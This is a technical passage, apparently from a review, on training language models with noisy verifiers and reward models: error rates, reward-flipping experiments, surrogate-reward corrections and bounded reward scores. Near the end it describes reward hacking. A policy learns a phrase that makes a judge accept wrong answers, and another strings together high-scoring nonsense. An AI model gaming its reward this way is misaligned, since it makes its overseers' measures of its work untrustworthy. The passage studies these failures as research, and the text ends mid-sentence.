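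Real prompts allow several right approaches and several wrong ones. The general equation multiplies the speed by the sum of the squares of every approach's share within its group, right or wrong. A single wrong approach contributes 1 to this sum, while four equally common ones contribute only 0.25 in total, so mistakes of many kinds take longer to remove. The right approach that was most common at the start eventually replaces the other right ones, with or without noise.

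### The last wrong answers

As a rule of thumb, Rad and colleagues estimate that noise slows training by a factor of 1/J, so a J of 0.5 would roughly double the number of steps. This estimate ignores the change in σ, which depends on how the errors divide between false positives and false negatives.

Late in training, almost all answers are right. A perfect judge fails only the rare wrong answer, so σ is tiny and that answer gets a very large negative advantage. A judge with false negatives also fails many right answers, so σ stays near √(FNR(1 − FNR)) and the wrong answer's advantage is much less negative. The share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t with false negatives and 1/t² without them.

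With an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.20, J is 0.70. According to the equation, reducing wrong answers from 10% to 1% then takes 3.9 times as many steps as with a perfect judge, and going from 1% to 0.1% takes 12 times as many. If all the errors are false positives and J is still 0.70, each stage takes only 1.2 times as many.

These figures assume very large groups. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed 2.65 in size, even for a rare wrong answer scored by a perfect judge. Averaging over the possible numbers of passes gives the expected learning speed for such groups. The table holds J at 0.70 and shows learning speed as a percentage of the speed with a perfect judge and the same group size.

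| Errors | Large groups, 90% wrong | Large groups, 1% wrong | Groups of 8, 90% wrong | Groups of 8, 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR 0, FNR 0.30 | 82% | 15% | 73% | 52% |
| FPR 0.10, FNR 0.20 | 56% | 17% | 65% | 56% |
| FPR 0.30, FNR 0 | 43% | 84% | 57% | 70% |

With groups of eight, false negatives still slow training more than false positives do near the end, but the difference is modest. At the start of training, false positives do more harm on prompts the policy usually gets wrong, because so many wrong answers pass that a right answer gets only a small advantage from passing.

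### When noise changes the outcome

Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise delays learning but does not change its final result as long as J is positive. This conclusion depends on several assumptions.

The errors must depend only on whether the answer is right. A judge that rejects every right answer written as a fraction has a false negative rate of 1 on those answers, whatever its average rate, and the policy learns to avoid fractions.

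The policy must also produce a right answer some of the time. If u is exactly 1, the factor u(1 − u) is zero and nothing changes, because there are no right answers to reinforce.

The theory also assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Many training runs include one, usually based on the KL divergence. If β is the strength of the penalty and u₀ the starting share of wrong answers, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance:

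β·[ln(u/(1 − u)) − ln(u₀/(1 − u₀))] = −η · (J/σ) · u(1 − u)

Suppose the starting policy is wrong 60% of the time and η/β is 5. With a perfect judge, training ends with 18% of answers wrong. With an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.20, it ends with 27% wrong, and further training does not bring this down to 18%. A misleading judge, with negative J, raises the share of wrong answers above 60%, but the penalty keeps it below 100%.

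Finally, the theory puts no limit on training, but under a fixed budget a slower run ends at a lower accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe a study with a fixed number of epochs, a KL penalty and no ratio clipping, in which independent flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Restoring ratio clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

### Unit tests with artificial errors

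Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program the model wrote against the problem's unit tests, then flipped each verdict independently at a chosen rate. They trained for 1,410 steps with groups of eight programs and no KL penalty. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs. Accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

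| J | FPR | FNR | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row, except for a small gain where J is zero. The runs were too short to test whether noisy training eventually catches up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

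The two runs with a J of 0.3 ended 1.4 points apart. Rad and colleagues connect this to the different rates of late convergence, but those rates favour the run without false negatives, which did worse. Early learning is a better explanation, because the policy was still wrong roughly 80% of the time at the end. For groups of eight at the model's starting accuracy, the equation gives 33% of the clean speed when all errors are false negatives and 27% when all are false positives. The actual gains were 40% and 23% of the clean gain. This comparison is rough because it treats all problems as equally hard.

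The equation is much less accurate for the last row. With a J of −0.1, it implies that the policy would decline at less than a tenth of the clean learning speed and lose under one point, but the policy lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that a declining policy writes longer answers, which the training software cuts off and assigns a reward of zero. That would add false negatives and lower J further.

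### Errors shared by a whole group

In these experiments, each answer's verdict was flipped independently. Real judges often make the same mistake on every answer to a prompt, for instance when one unit test is faulty. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared four ways of grouping the errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each and sampled 16 programs per problem. The reward was the share of tests passed, so it could take four values.

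The verdicts for one problem form a grid with 16 rows, one per program, and three columns, one per test. The noise flipped single cells, whole rows, whole columns or the entire grid, each with probability p. All four kinds of noise give a program with true reward r the same expected reward, p + (1 − 2p)r, but the results differed. The table gives final scores with p at 10%, including those of GLM4 9B, a model of similar size.

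| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Entire table | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for all programs | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| One program, on all tests | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single cells | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Flipping the whole group did less harm than flipping separate programs or cells. The evidence for this is weak, because each of the last three rows comes from two runs for Qwen3 8B and one for GLM4 9B.

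Flipping the entire table replaces each reward r with 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage. If A is the clean advantage, the policy receives A with probability 1 − p and −A with probability p, so the expected advantage is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.20, the expected advantage has the same sign as the clean one and is 1 − 2p = 60% as large. The factor 1 − 2p is J for a judge whose FPR and FNR both equal p.

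Flipping the rewards of single answers changes how the answers rank within the group. In the earlier group of eight, the two right answers each have an advantage of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58. If the judge passes one wrong answer, all three passing answers have an advantage of +1.29, and the policy learns as much from the wrong one as from either right one. But averaged over many draws at p = 0.10, the gap between right and wrong answers in this group is still 78% of its size without errors, close to the 80% for whole-group flips.

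The two patterns differ more when all 16 programs are right. Whole-group flips leave the rewards identical, so the advantages stay at zero. If each reward instead flips separately with 10% probability, there is an 81% chance that at least one program is marked as failing. If exactly one is, its advantage is nearly −4. Groups in which every program is right become more common as the policy improves, so separate flips add more random updates later in training. Plesner and colleagues caution that this kind of algebra cannot prove which pattern gives the better policy.

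Whole-group noise was tested most thoroughly, with three to six runs at each rate. The late score in the next table is the average of two evaluations near the end of training.

| Groups flipped | Late score | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
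| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

With up to 20% noise, the average stayed within one point of clean training, but the intervals include losses of about three points or more. They also cover only differences between training runs tested on the same 90 problems, so results on new problems could vary more.

At its best, the policy trained with 40% noise solved 75.6% of problems on the first try, compared with 81.4% after clean training. With 16 tries, both policies solved 89.4%. The policy trained with noise could still solve as many problems, but less reliably.

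At a noise rate of 50%, J is zero, and the late score averaged 0.355 but varied greatly between runs. The best score during each run still averaged 0.599, well above the untrained model's 0.487. This is consistent with the theory because Plesner and colleagues left one part of the reward free of noise. A response without a properly marked block of code always received −0.25. The policy could therefore learn to present its code correctly even when the test results were useless, which may also explain part of the gain at lower noise rates.

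The factor 1 − 2p also applies only to the gradient before ratio clipping. Once an answer's probability has risen past the clipping limit, a positive advantage no longer contributes a gradient, but a negative one still does, so clean and reversed updates no longer cancel exactly. Training also used the Adam optimiser, which rescales its steps, so a smaller expected gradient does not necessarily produce a proportionally smaller step.

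A smaller check used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen3 8B scored 0.540 before training, and its best scores after training were 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with 30% of groups flipped. Each post-training score comes from one run.

### Swapping false positives and false negatives

Plesner and colleagues also trained with 25 combinations of error rates, 20 of them unequal. Because of how they added noise, we can't tell from these runs which kind of error does more harm.

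For each group, they made two independent random draws. With probability FNR, every pass in the group became a fail, and with probability FPR, every fail became a pass. If only one of these happens, all the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero. If both happen, the advantages change sign. The possible outcomes are

- clean advantages, with probability (1 − FNR)(1 − FPR)
- reversed advantages, with probability FNR × FPR
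- no advantages, with probability FNR + FPR − 2 × FNR × FPR

Swapping the two error rates does not change any of the three probabilities. For example, with one rate at 0.30 and the other at 0.10, the policy receives clean advantages 63% of the time, reversed ones 3% of the time and none 34% of the time. The penalty for missing code barely changes this result.

The best score was 0.860 with a false negative rate of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 0.15, and 0.886 with the two rates swapped. The training signal had essentially the same distribution in both runs, so the 2.6-point difference shows how much single runs can vary by chance. The experiment by Rad and colleagues can distinguish the effects of false negatives and false positives because it flipped each answer separately.

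The 50% settings again show that error rates alone do not determine the result. In both cases, FPR and FNR are 0.50 and J is zero. With two separate draws, half of all groups have no advantages and a quarter have reversed ones, and the best score was 0.781. With a single draw that flips the entire table, half of all groups have reversed advantages, and the best score averaged 0.599.

### Flipped questions in mathematics

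Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, also flipped all the rewards for randomly chosen questions, but used PPO. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, with four answers per question and no KL penalty. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with rewards flipped for 40% of questions. Training collapsed when rewards were flipped for 50% of questions.

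The results cover the first 150 steps, with a batch size of 128. The model therefore trained on fewer than 20,000 questions, about a third of the set, so a wrong verdict had little chance to repeat. An answer key with 40% wrong entries could do more harm over several passes through the data, particularly if the wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes.

Lv and colleagues also rewarded the same model for using any of 40 stock phrases, such as "First, I need to", without checking its answers. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21% before it declined. Most of the rise from 5% to 72% therefore required no information about which answers were right. The noisy verdicts raised accuracy about 2 points above the phrase reward's peak, and the clean ones about 6.

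Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, even though J is zero for such rewards. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One possibility is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems before, since it could complete 54.6% of them from memory when given the first 60% of each problem.

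Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B tolerated far less noise. Its accuracy fell to zero when they flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, even though J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. They attribute the collapse to the model's weak reasoning ability, which also limited its progress with clean rewards.

PPO may have made the problem worse. It takes its baseline from a critic, a second network that estimates the expected reward, rather than from the group's average. Suppose a policy answers 5% of questions correctly and the reward is flipped on 30% of questions. An accurate critic then expects a reward of 0.32. A wrong answer has an advantage of −0.32 on a normal question and +0.68 on a flipped one, so the average is only −0.02, but individual advantages vary widely around it. In GRPO, if every answer in a group is wrong, every advantage is zero whether or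 not the question is flipped.

The choice of baseline may also explain a disagreement about single-answer flips. Lv and colleagues consider them a minor problem that only slows convergence, while Plesner and colleagues saw lower scores with them than with whole-group flips. With a critic, independent errors partly average out over the answers to a question, whereas a whole-group flip pushes all the answers in the wrong direction. GRPO's group average cancels only errors that all the answers share. Neither team compared GRPO with an algorithm that uses a critic, so this explanation is untested.

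### Language models as judges

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass each test. They trained Qwen3 8B once with a 4-billion-parameter judge and once with a 30-billion-parameter judge, and measured the true score by running the tests.

With the larger judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869, slightly below the 0.884 from clean training. With the smaller judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652. Both judges accepted more than 90% of true passes, but failures made up a larger share of the results the smaller judge accepted.

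The smaller judge's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true passes it accepts, was between 0.72 and 0.85. If 65% to 80% of results were passes, flipping 40% of verdicts at random would give an F1 of about 0.7. Yet the policy trained with 40% of groups flipped peaked at 0.817, well above the 0.704 reached with the smaller judge. The kind of error therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of errors, although the two experiments' training code may have handled missing code differently.

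The smaller judge's rewards also kept rising while the true score fell. Random errors with fixed rates and a positive J cannot cause this, because the average reward is then FPR + J × accuracy, which rises only when the policy's accuracy does. Either the judge's errors depended on what the policy wrote, or the policy improved only on the training problems, where Plesner and colleagues recorded the judge's rewards.

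## Correcting rewards with known or estimated error rates

A designer who knows how often a judge is wrong can replace its outputs with numbers whose average equals the true reward. Natarajan and colleagues proposed this in 2013 for classifiers that learn from mislabelled data. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) applied it to reinforcement learning and called the new numbers surrogate rewards.

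### The surrogate reward

A judge with random errors gives an answer FPR + J·r* on average, where r* is the true reward. Solving for r*, and using the observed reward r in place of its average, gives

r̂ = (r − FPR) / J

With an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.20, J is 0.70. An observed 1 becomes 0.90/0.70 = 1.286, and an observed 0 becomes −0.10/0.70 = −0.143. The averages are then

- for a right answer, 0.80 × 1.286 + 0.20 × (−0.143) = 1
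- for a wrong answer, 0.10 × 1.286 + 0.90 × (−0.143) = 0

The formula makes the reward correct only on average over many verdicts, and it doesn't fix individual errors. A wrong answer that the judge passes now gets a reward of 1.286 instead of 1.

The correction works whenever J is not zero, even if J is negative because the judge passes incorrect outputs more often than correct ones. If the FPR and the FNR are both 0.60, J is −0.20, so a pass becomes a reward of −2 and a failure becomes +3. The corrected reward still averages 1 for correct outputs and 0 for incorrect ones.

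For rewards with more than two levels, Wang and colleagues use a confusion matrix C. The entry in row j and column k is the probability that the agent observes the reward R_k when the true reward is R_j. If R is the list of true values, the surrogate values are

R̂ = C⁻¹ R

Multiplying both sides by C shows why. Each row of C gives a weighted average of the surrogate values over all the rewards the agent might observe, and that average must equal the true reward for that row.

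Suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and a faulty sensor reports a 2 as a 0 in 30% of cases but makes no other errors. The surrogate values are 0, 1 and about 2.86, because 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 2.86 ≈ 2. They are not evenly spaced as the true rewards are, so with three or more reward levels, the correction may not be as simple as rescaling the rewards and adding a constant.

For continuous rewards, the method also divides the reward range into intervals and treats each as a level. Narrower intervals reduce the rounding error but enlarge the matrix. For a pendulum task, Wang and colleagues used 17 intervals, which require a matrix with 289 entries.

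### What the correction costs

Dividing by a small J produces large surrogate rewards with opposite signs. The table assumes equal false-positive and false-negative rates.

| Each error rate | J | A pass becomes | A failure becomes | Standard deviation for one answer | 1/J² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.21 | −0.21 | 0.51 | 2 |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 2.17 | −1.17 | 1.59 | 11 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 5.50 | −4.50 | 4.97 | 100 |

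Wang and colleagues prove that the variance of the surrogate is at least that of the true reward and at most M²·R_max²/det(C)², where M is the number of reward levels and R_max is the largest reward. With pass-or-fail rewards, det(C) is J. The upper limit is loose, since for the earlier hundred answers, of which 40 are right, the limit is 8.2 and the surrogate's variance is 0.48.

They also give an upper bound on the number of samples needed by a version of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. Q-learning with surrogate rewards still converges to the best policy, but the bound grows by a factor of 1/det(C)². Real training may need fewer samples than the bound.

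The surrogate contains no more information than the verdict. Dividing by J scales the gap between right and wrong answers and the noise by the same factor. The correction helps when the level of the reward matters as well as the gap. For example, in CartPole the agent earns +1 for every step it keeps a pole upright. If a fault turns 60% of these rewards into −1, the average is −0.2 per step, and the agent does best by letting the pole fall immediately. The surrogate turns an observed +1 into +4 and leaves −1 unchanged, which restores the average to +1.

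### Estimating the rates from repeated rewards

Designers seldom know the confusion matrix. Wang and colleagues estimate it by recording every reward the agent observes for each action in each situation. They take the most common value as the true reward, count how often the other values appear, and pool these counts over all situations.

The average share of repeated readings that disagree with the majority underestimates the error rate when there are few repetitions. If each reading is wrong 20% of the time, an average of only 16% are in the minority when there are three readings, because two matching errors outvote the correct reading.

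The method also requires the true reward to be deterministic. Suppose the observed reward for an action is 1 in 80% of observations and 0 in the rest. The true reward may always be 1, with a sensor that misses it a fifth of the time, or the true reward may be 1 only 80% of the time, with a perfect sensor. The observed rewards look the same in both cases, but only the first case needs correction.

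Error rates are also hard to estimate from repeated verdicts when the policy is a language model. The policy seldom writes exactly the same answer twice, and rechecking an answer with the same unit tests usually produces the same verdict, even if it is wrong. Developers therefore have to test the judge on answers whose correctness they already know.

### Results on control tasks and Atari games

Wang and colleagues tested the correction on small simulated tasks, using noise weights where higher values mean more errors. On CartPole, where the maximum score is 200, the correction made little difference under light noise and a large one under heavy noise. At a weight of 0.1, Q-learning scored 170 without correction, 166 with the true confusion matrix, and 182 with an estimated one. At 0.7, the scores were 57, 178, and 172, respectively.

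They also trained PPO on five Atari games, clipping the games' rewards to −1, 0 or 1. Screen images almost never repeat exactly, so they treated neighbouring frames as one situation for the estimate. The table gives average scores at a noise weight of 0.3.

| Game | No correction | True matrix | Estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 538 | 1,669 | 1,543 |
| Carnival | 920 | 4,220 | 4,094 |
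| Phoenix | 2,600 | 4,172 | 2,589 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,110 | 1,470 | 1,591 |
| Seaquest | 409 | 728 | 262 |

The paper reports an 80.8% improvement with the estimated matrix. This figure compares the total points across all five games, so Carnival accounts for most of it. Phoenix did not improve, and Seaquest got worse.

### The distributional reward critic

The surrogate reward depends only on the observed value, not on the situation in which the agent received it. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, instead train a network, the reward critic, to predict the observed reward from the situation, the action and the next situation. The critic outputs a probability for each reward interval, and the method takes the most probable interval as the true one. The network generalizes across similar situations,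 so the agent doesn't need to revisit any of them exactly.

A more general version also works when the range of rewards and the number of intervals are unknown. It trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and selects the number at which the prediction loss stops rising. It estimates the range from the rewards in the latest 20 rounds of training, because older, lower rewards would otherwise keep the estimated maximum too low as the policy improves.

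On four simulated robots, each version of the critic had the best result, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 combinations of task and noise. The best competing method did so in 11 or 12. The surrogate reward with the true matrix did worse than uncorrected PPO on two of the four robots. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the surrogate reward cannot use the situation to remove noise and has a scaling setting that they could not tune without the true rewards.

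The critic requires the true interval to be the most common reading. The tests met this condition even with 70% of the rewards moved to other intervals, because the errors were spread over many intervals. With six intervals, the true one kept 30% of the readings and each of the other five received 14%. A pass-or-fail judge that rejects more than half of right answers would violate the condition, although the surrogate formula could still correct for its errors.

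### Why normalisation cancels the correction

For pass-or-fail rewards, the correction r̂ = (r − FPR)/J subtracts one constant and divides by another, and GRPO's group normalisation cancels both steps. In the hundred-answer example, each pass becomes 1.286 and each fail becomes −0.143. The mean is then 0.40, the true share of right answers, and the standard deviation is 0.693, so the advantages are still +1.28 and −0.78. The correction would change the advantages only if J were negative, which would reverse their signs.

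El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, solve this by changing what the algorithm divides by. They subtract the group mean from the surrogate rewards as usual, but then divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have. The estimated variance is

Z = Var(r̂) − [ m·FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − m)·FPR(1 − FPR) ] / J²

where m is the mean surrogate reward in the group. The part after the minus sign is the variance that the judge's errors add. For the hundred answers, Z is 0.481 − 0.241 = 0.24, the variance of a perfect judge's verdicts. Accepted answers then get an advantage of +1.81 and rejected ones −1.11. The average gap between right and wrong answers is 2.04, as with a perfect judge, compared with 1.44 before the correction.

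Z is much less reliable in a small group. El Mansouri and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt. At that group size, with a false positive rate of 0.30 and a false negative rate of 0.40, Z is zero if one answer passes and 0.89 if two pass, even though the variance of a pass-or-fail reward cannot exceed 0.25. When Z is zero or negative, the algorithm replaces it with a small positive constant, and dividing by the square root of that constant can make the advantages very large. The published tests of this version used lower error rates.

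In Dr. GRPO, the surrogate reward multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which on average gives exactly the update that true rewards would give. Multiplying the strength of the KL penalty by J and dividing the learning rate by J would give the same update without a surrogate. When all prompts share one pair of error rates, the correction therefore restores the weight of the reward relative to the penalty but cannot change which answers the update favours.

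### Gains from noise-corrected GRPO

The method needs both error rates. To estimate them, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems, altered half of the correct solutions by changing numbers or adding bugs, and counted the reward model's errors on both halves. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this gave 747 right and 747 wrong solutions. Their theory guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the estimate of J is within 0.108 of its true value. The choice of wrong solutions is probably a bigger concern than random error, since a reward model may easily detect an altered number but miss the mistakes a policy makes on its own.

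They first flipped correct verdicts at rates they chose, so that the correction could use those exact rates. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO.

| Model | FPR, FNR | No correction | Corrected | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.10, 0.20 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.40, 0.50 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.10, 0.20 | 59.8% | 71.0% | 65.7% |
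| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.40, 0.50 | 35.0% | 38.5% | 65.7% |

The correction helped in every row but recovered only part of the loss when J was 0.10. In the third row, it did 5 points better than training on the true rewards. The paper suggests that the correction also acts as regularisation, but the gain could also be due to chance, because the average update is the same in both cases and each result comes from a single run.

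With real reward models and estimated error rates, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K. The largest gain came with AceMath-7B-RM, which rarely accepted a wrong solution but rejected 39% of correct ones. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, and the correction added 1.5 points for one policy and 0.1 for the other.

In the experiments with ordinary GRPO, one version applied the surrogate reward but then divided by the surrogate's own standard deviation. This should give the same advantages as no correction, so comparing this version with the uncorrected one unintentionally measures how much results vary by chance.

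| Source of the verdicts | No correction | Surrogate, ordinary normalisation | Surrogate divided by √Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| True verdicts with random flips | 75.7% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B reward model | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

The first two columns differ by up to 3.7 points, so training runs that should be equivalent can differ by more than the full method's gains of 2.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues interpret the drop to 72.8% as evidence that the surrogate is harmful without the variance adjustment, but their algebra implies that the unadjusted surrogate should have no effect. The full method improved results in all three cases, which is weak evidence that it works.

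Their main experiments also left out ratio clipping. In shorter runs with the usual PPO clipping limits, the correction still added 4 to 8 points for Llama-3.2-1B. With much tighter limits, it added about 1 point under light and moderate noise and subtracted 1 under heavy noise.

### Backward and forward corrections

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two corrections for imperfect verifiers, such as a rule-based checker that rejects 12/36 when the answer key says 1/3. According to Gupta and Joshi, both corrections take effect after group normalisation.

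The backward correction recomputes the reward from both error rates, as the surrogate reward does, and becomes noisy in the same way when J is small. The forward correction reweights the update and needs only the FNR. To see how one rate can be enough, give each accepted answer a weight equal to the FNR and each rejected answer a weight of −(1 − FNR). With an FNR of 0.20, these weights are +0.20 and −0.80. A right answer then has an average weight of

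0.80 × 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.80 = 0

whatever the FPR is. If the FPR is 0.10, a wrong answer averages 0.10 × 0.20 − 0.90 × 0.80 = −0.70. The gap between the two is J, so the update has the right direction but is smaller than a perfect judge's. Nothing is divided by J, which keeps the weights below 1 in size. Cai and colleagues found that the forward version converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

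They estimate the FNR during training by sending about 10% of the answers the rules reject to a small language model. This works only if that model is fairly accurate. Suppose the rules accept 32 of 40 right answers and reject all 60 wrong ones, so the true FNR is 20%. If the small model had the same error rates as the earlier language-model judge on MATH-500 (an FPR of 33.6% and an FNR of 16.2%), it would approve 27 of the 68 rejected answers, and the estimated FNR would be 46%.

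Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier's false negatives depended on the answer's format, the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, the gain over a rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Uncorrected noise also reduced performance outside the training task. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

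*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) corrects each group by assuming that every verdict flips with the same probability p. It estimates the true share of right answers as (m − p)/(1 − 2p), where m is the observed share of passes. With p at 0.10, the estimate is 19% for two passes among eight answers and only 3% for one pass. The method uses this estimate to reweight the group's advantages. This addresses the lone false positive, which ordinary normalisation gives the highest possible advantage. But the developer chooses p, and setting it too high would also suppress the first right answers to a hard problem.

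### Error rates that vary

All of these corrections rely on average error rates, but a judge's errors are rarely spread evenly. Suppose a judge rejects 50% of right answers that are terse but only 10% of those with full explanations. If a quarter of right answers are terse, the overall FNR is 0.20. With an FPR of 0.10, the surrogate reward averages 0.57 for terse right answers and 1.14 for explained ones. The correction widens the gap between them from 0.40 to 0.57, which further strengthens the policy's incentive to write long answers.

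Error rates also differ between problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Using a single average rate would undercorrect rewards on the hard problems, where right answers are already scarce. In another study, a rule-based checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53 across eight answers to the same problem, although shared difficulty may explain part of this. The formula for Z assumes independent errors, so it subtracts the wrong amount when errors within a group are correlated.

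Even a correct estimate can go out of date. In the earlier example, a verifier's FPR rose from 32% to 83% as the answers came from stronger models. With a constant FNR of 10%, J would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.07. Dr. GRPO would then need to multiply its advantages by 14, but a correction based on the first measurement would multiply them by 1.7. Rechecking rejected answers cannot detect such a change, because the new errors are among the accepted ones. *Online Learning Using Only Peer Prediction* (2019) notes that two separate error rates are generally harder to estimate than one, especially when they vary over time.

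When a model supplies its own rewards, its errors also tend to be biased in one direction. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) measures this bias by dividing under-rewarding by over-rewarding. For symmetric random flips, this quotient should equal the ratio of right to wrong answers, which is 0.67 for a policy with 40% accuracy. A lower value means the model over-rewards its answers. Calculating the quotient requires the true rewards, so researchers can use it to diagnose the problem in an experiment but not to correct ordinary training.

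Wrong answer keys are even harder to correct for when they match the policy's own mistakes. Suppose that in the earlier problem, where the key is 12 instead of 15, 12 is also the policy's most common mistake. J is negative for this problem, but a correction based on the average J of 0.70 strengthens the push towards 12 by about 43% in Dr. GRPO. Knowing that 10% of the keys are wrong doesn't help, because the rate doesn't show which ones. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the forward correction failed on such labels even with the true noise rates, and only rechecking the labels helped.

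Gupta and Joshi also point out that nobody has tested the backward and forward corrections or noise-corrected GRPO against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. Suppose the FPR is 0.10, the FNR is 0.20, and a certain phrase always makes the judge accept a wrong answer. Without correction, wrong answers containing the phrase receive a reward of 1, while right answers average 0.80. With the surrogate reward, these values become 1.286 and 1, so the correction increases the advantage of using the phrase from 0.20 to 0.29.

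## Bounding the scores of a fixed reward model

When a pass-or-fail judge accepts a wrong answer, the error is at most the gap between a pass and a fail. A preference reward model's score has no upper limit, so one mistake can be many times larger than the real differences between answers.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from its training runs. When a user asked for help with slides on chip design in aerospace, the policy's answer began "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". The policy had learned to string together words that raise the score, whether or not they form a sensible answer.

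### What one outlier does to an update

Suppose the policy samples four answers to a prompt. The reward model gives A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and 2, which reflect their real quality. D is nonsense, but it scores 12. The table compares the raw scores with two bounded versions. One caps scores at 3. The other applies the sigmoid function σ to the score minus 1, where 1 is the score of an ordinary reference answer. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the four.

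| Answer | Raw score | Advantage | Clipped at 3 | Advantage | Sigmoid | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −3.75 | 0 | −1.50 | 0.27 | −0.36 |
| B | 1 | −2.75 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| C | 2 | −1.75 | 2 | +0.50 | 0.73 | +0.11 |
| D (nonsense) | 12 | +8.25 | 3 | +1.50 | 1.00 | +0.37 |

With raw scores, the outlier raises the average so much that C, the best real answer, gets a negative advantage. Both bounded versions make C more likely. D has the highest advantage in every version because neither transformation changes the order of the scores.

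Bounding also reduces the policy's incentive to produce even stranger answers. Raising D's score from 12 to 20 adds 8 points of raw reward, but nothing under the hard limit and less than 0.0001 under the sigmoid. Very high scores often belong to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Pan and colleagues note that even a small rewording gives the reward model an input that probably wasn't in its training data, which helps explain why scores can change a lot when only an answer's wording changes.

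In PPO, large scores also disturb the critic, which learns to predict rewards by minimising the squared error. If it predicts 2 and the reward is 12, the error is 10, and the gradient for that answer is ten times as large as for an error of 1. GRPO has no critic, and its normalisation limits the damage. In the example, GRPO would give D an advantage of 1.71 with raw scores and 1.38 with the sigmoid.

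### Hard limits

The simplest remedy is to clip scores to a range from −c to c. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this while studying why trained policies write longer answers. A suitable c improved PPO's results when answers stayed about as long as the starting model's. A limit of 1 hindered learning with ReMax, a simpler algorithm without a critic. In the four-answer example, that limit would give B, C and D the same reward. The paper concludes that clipping needs careful tuning.

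Setting the limits from recent scores avoids the tuning, but errors in those scores can then shift the limits. Fu and colleagues tested clipping scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean. If the policy exploits the reward model until the mean rises from 1 to 8, and the standard deviation stays at 2, the ceiling rises from 3 to 10. This may be why the method failed in their comparison, while a fixed ceiling of 5 reduced reward hacking in a separate test.

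### A score as a preference probability

Fu and colleagues recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

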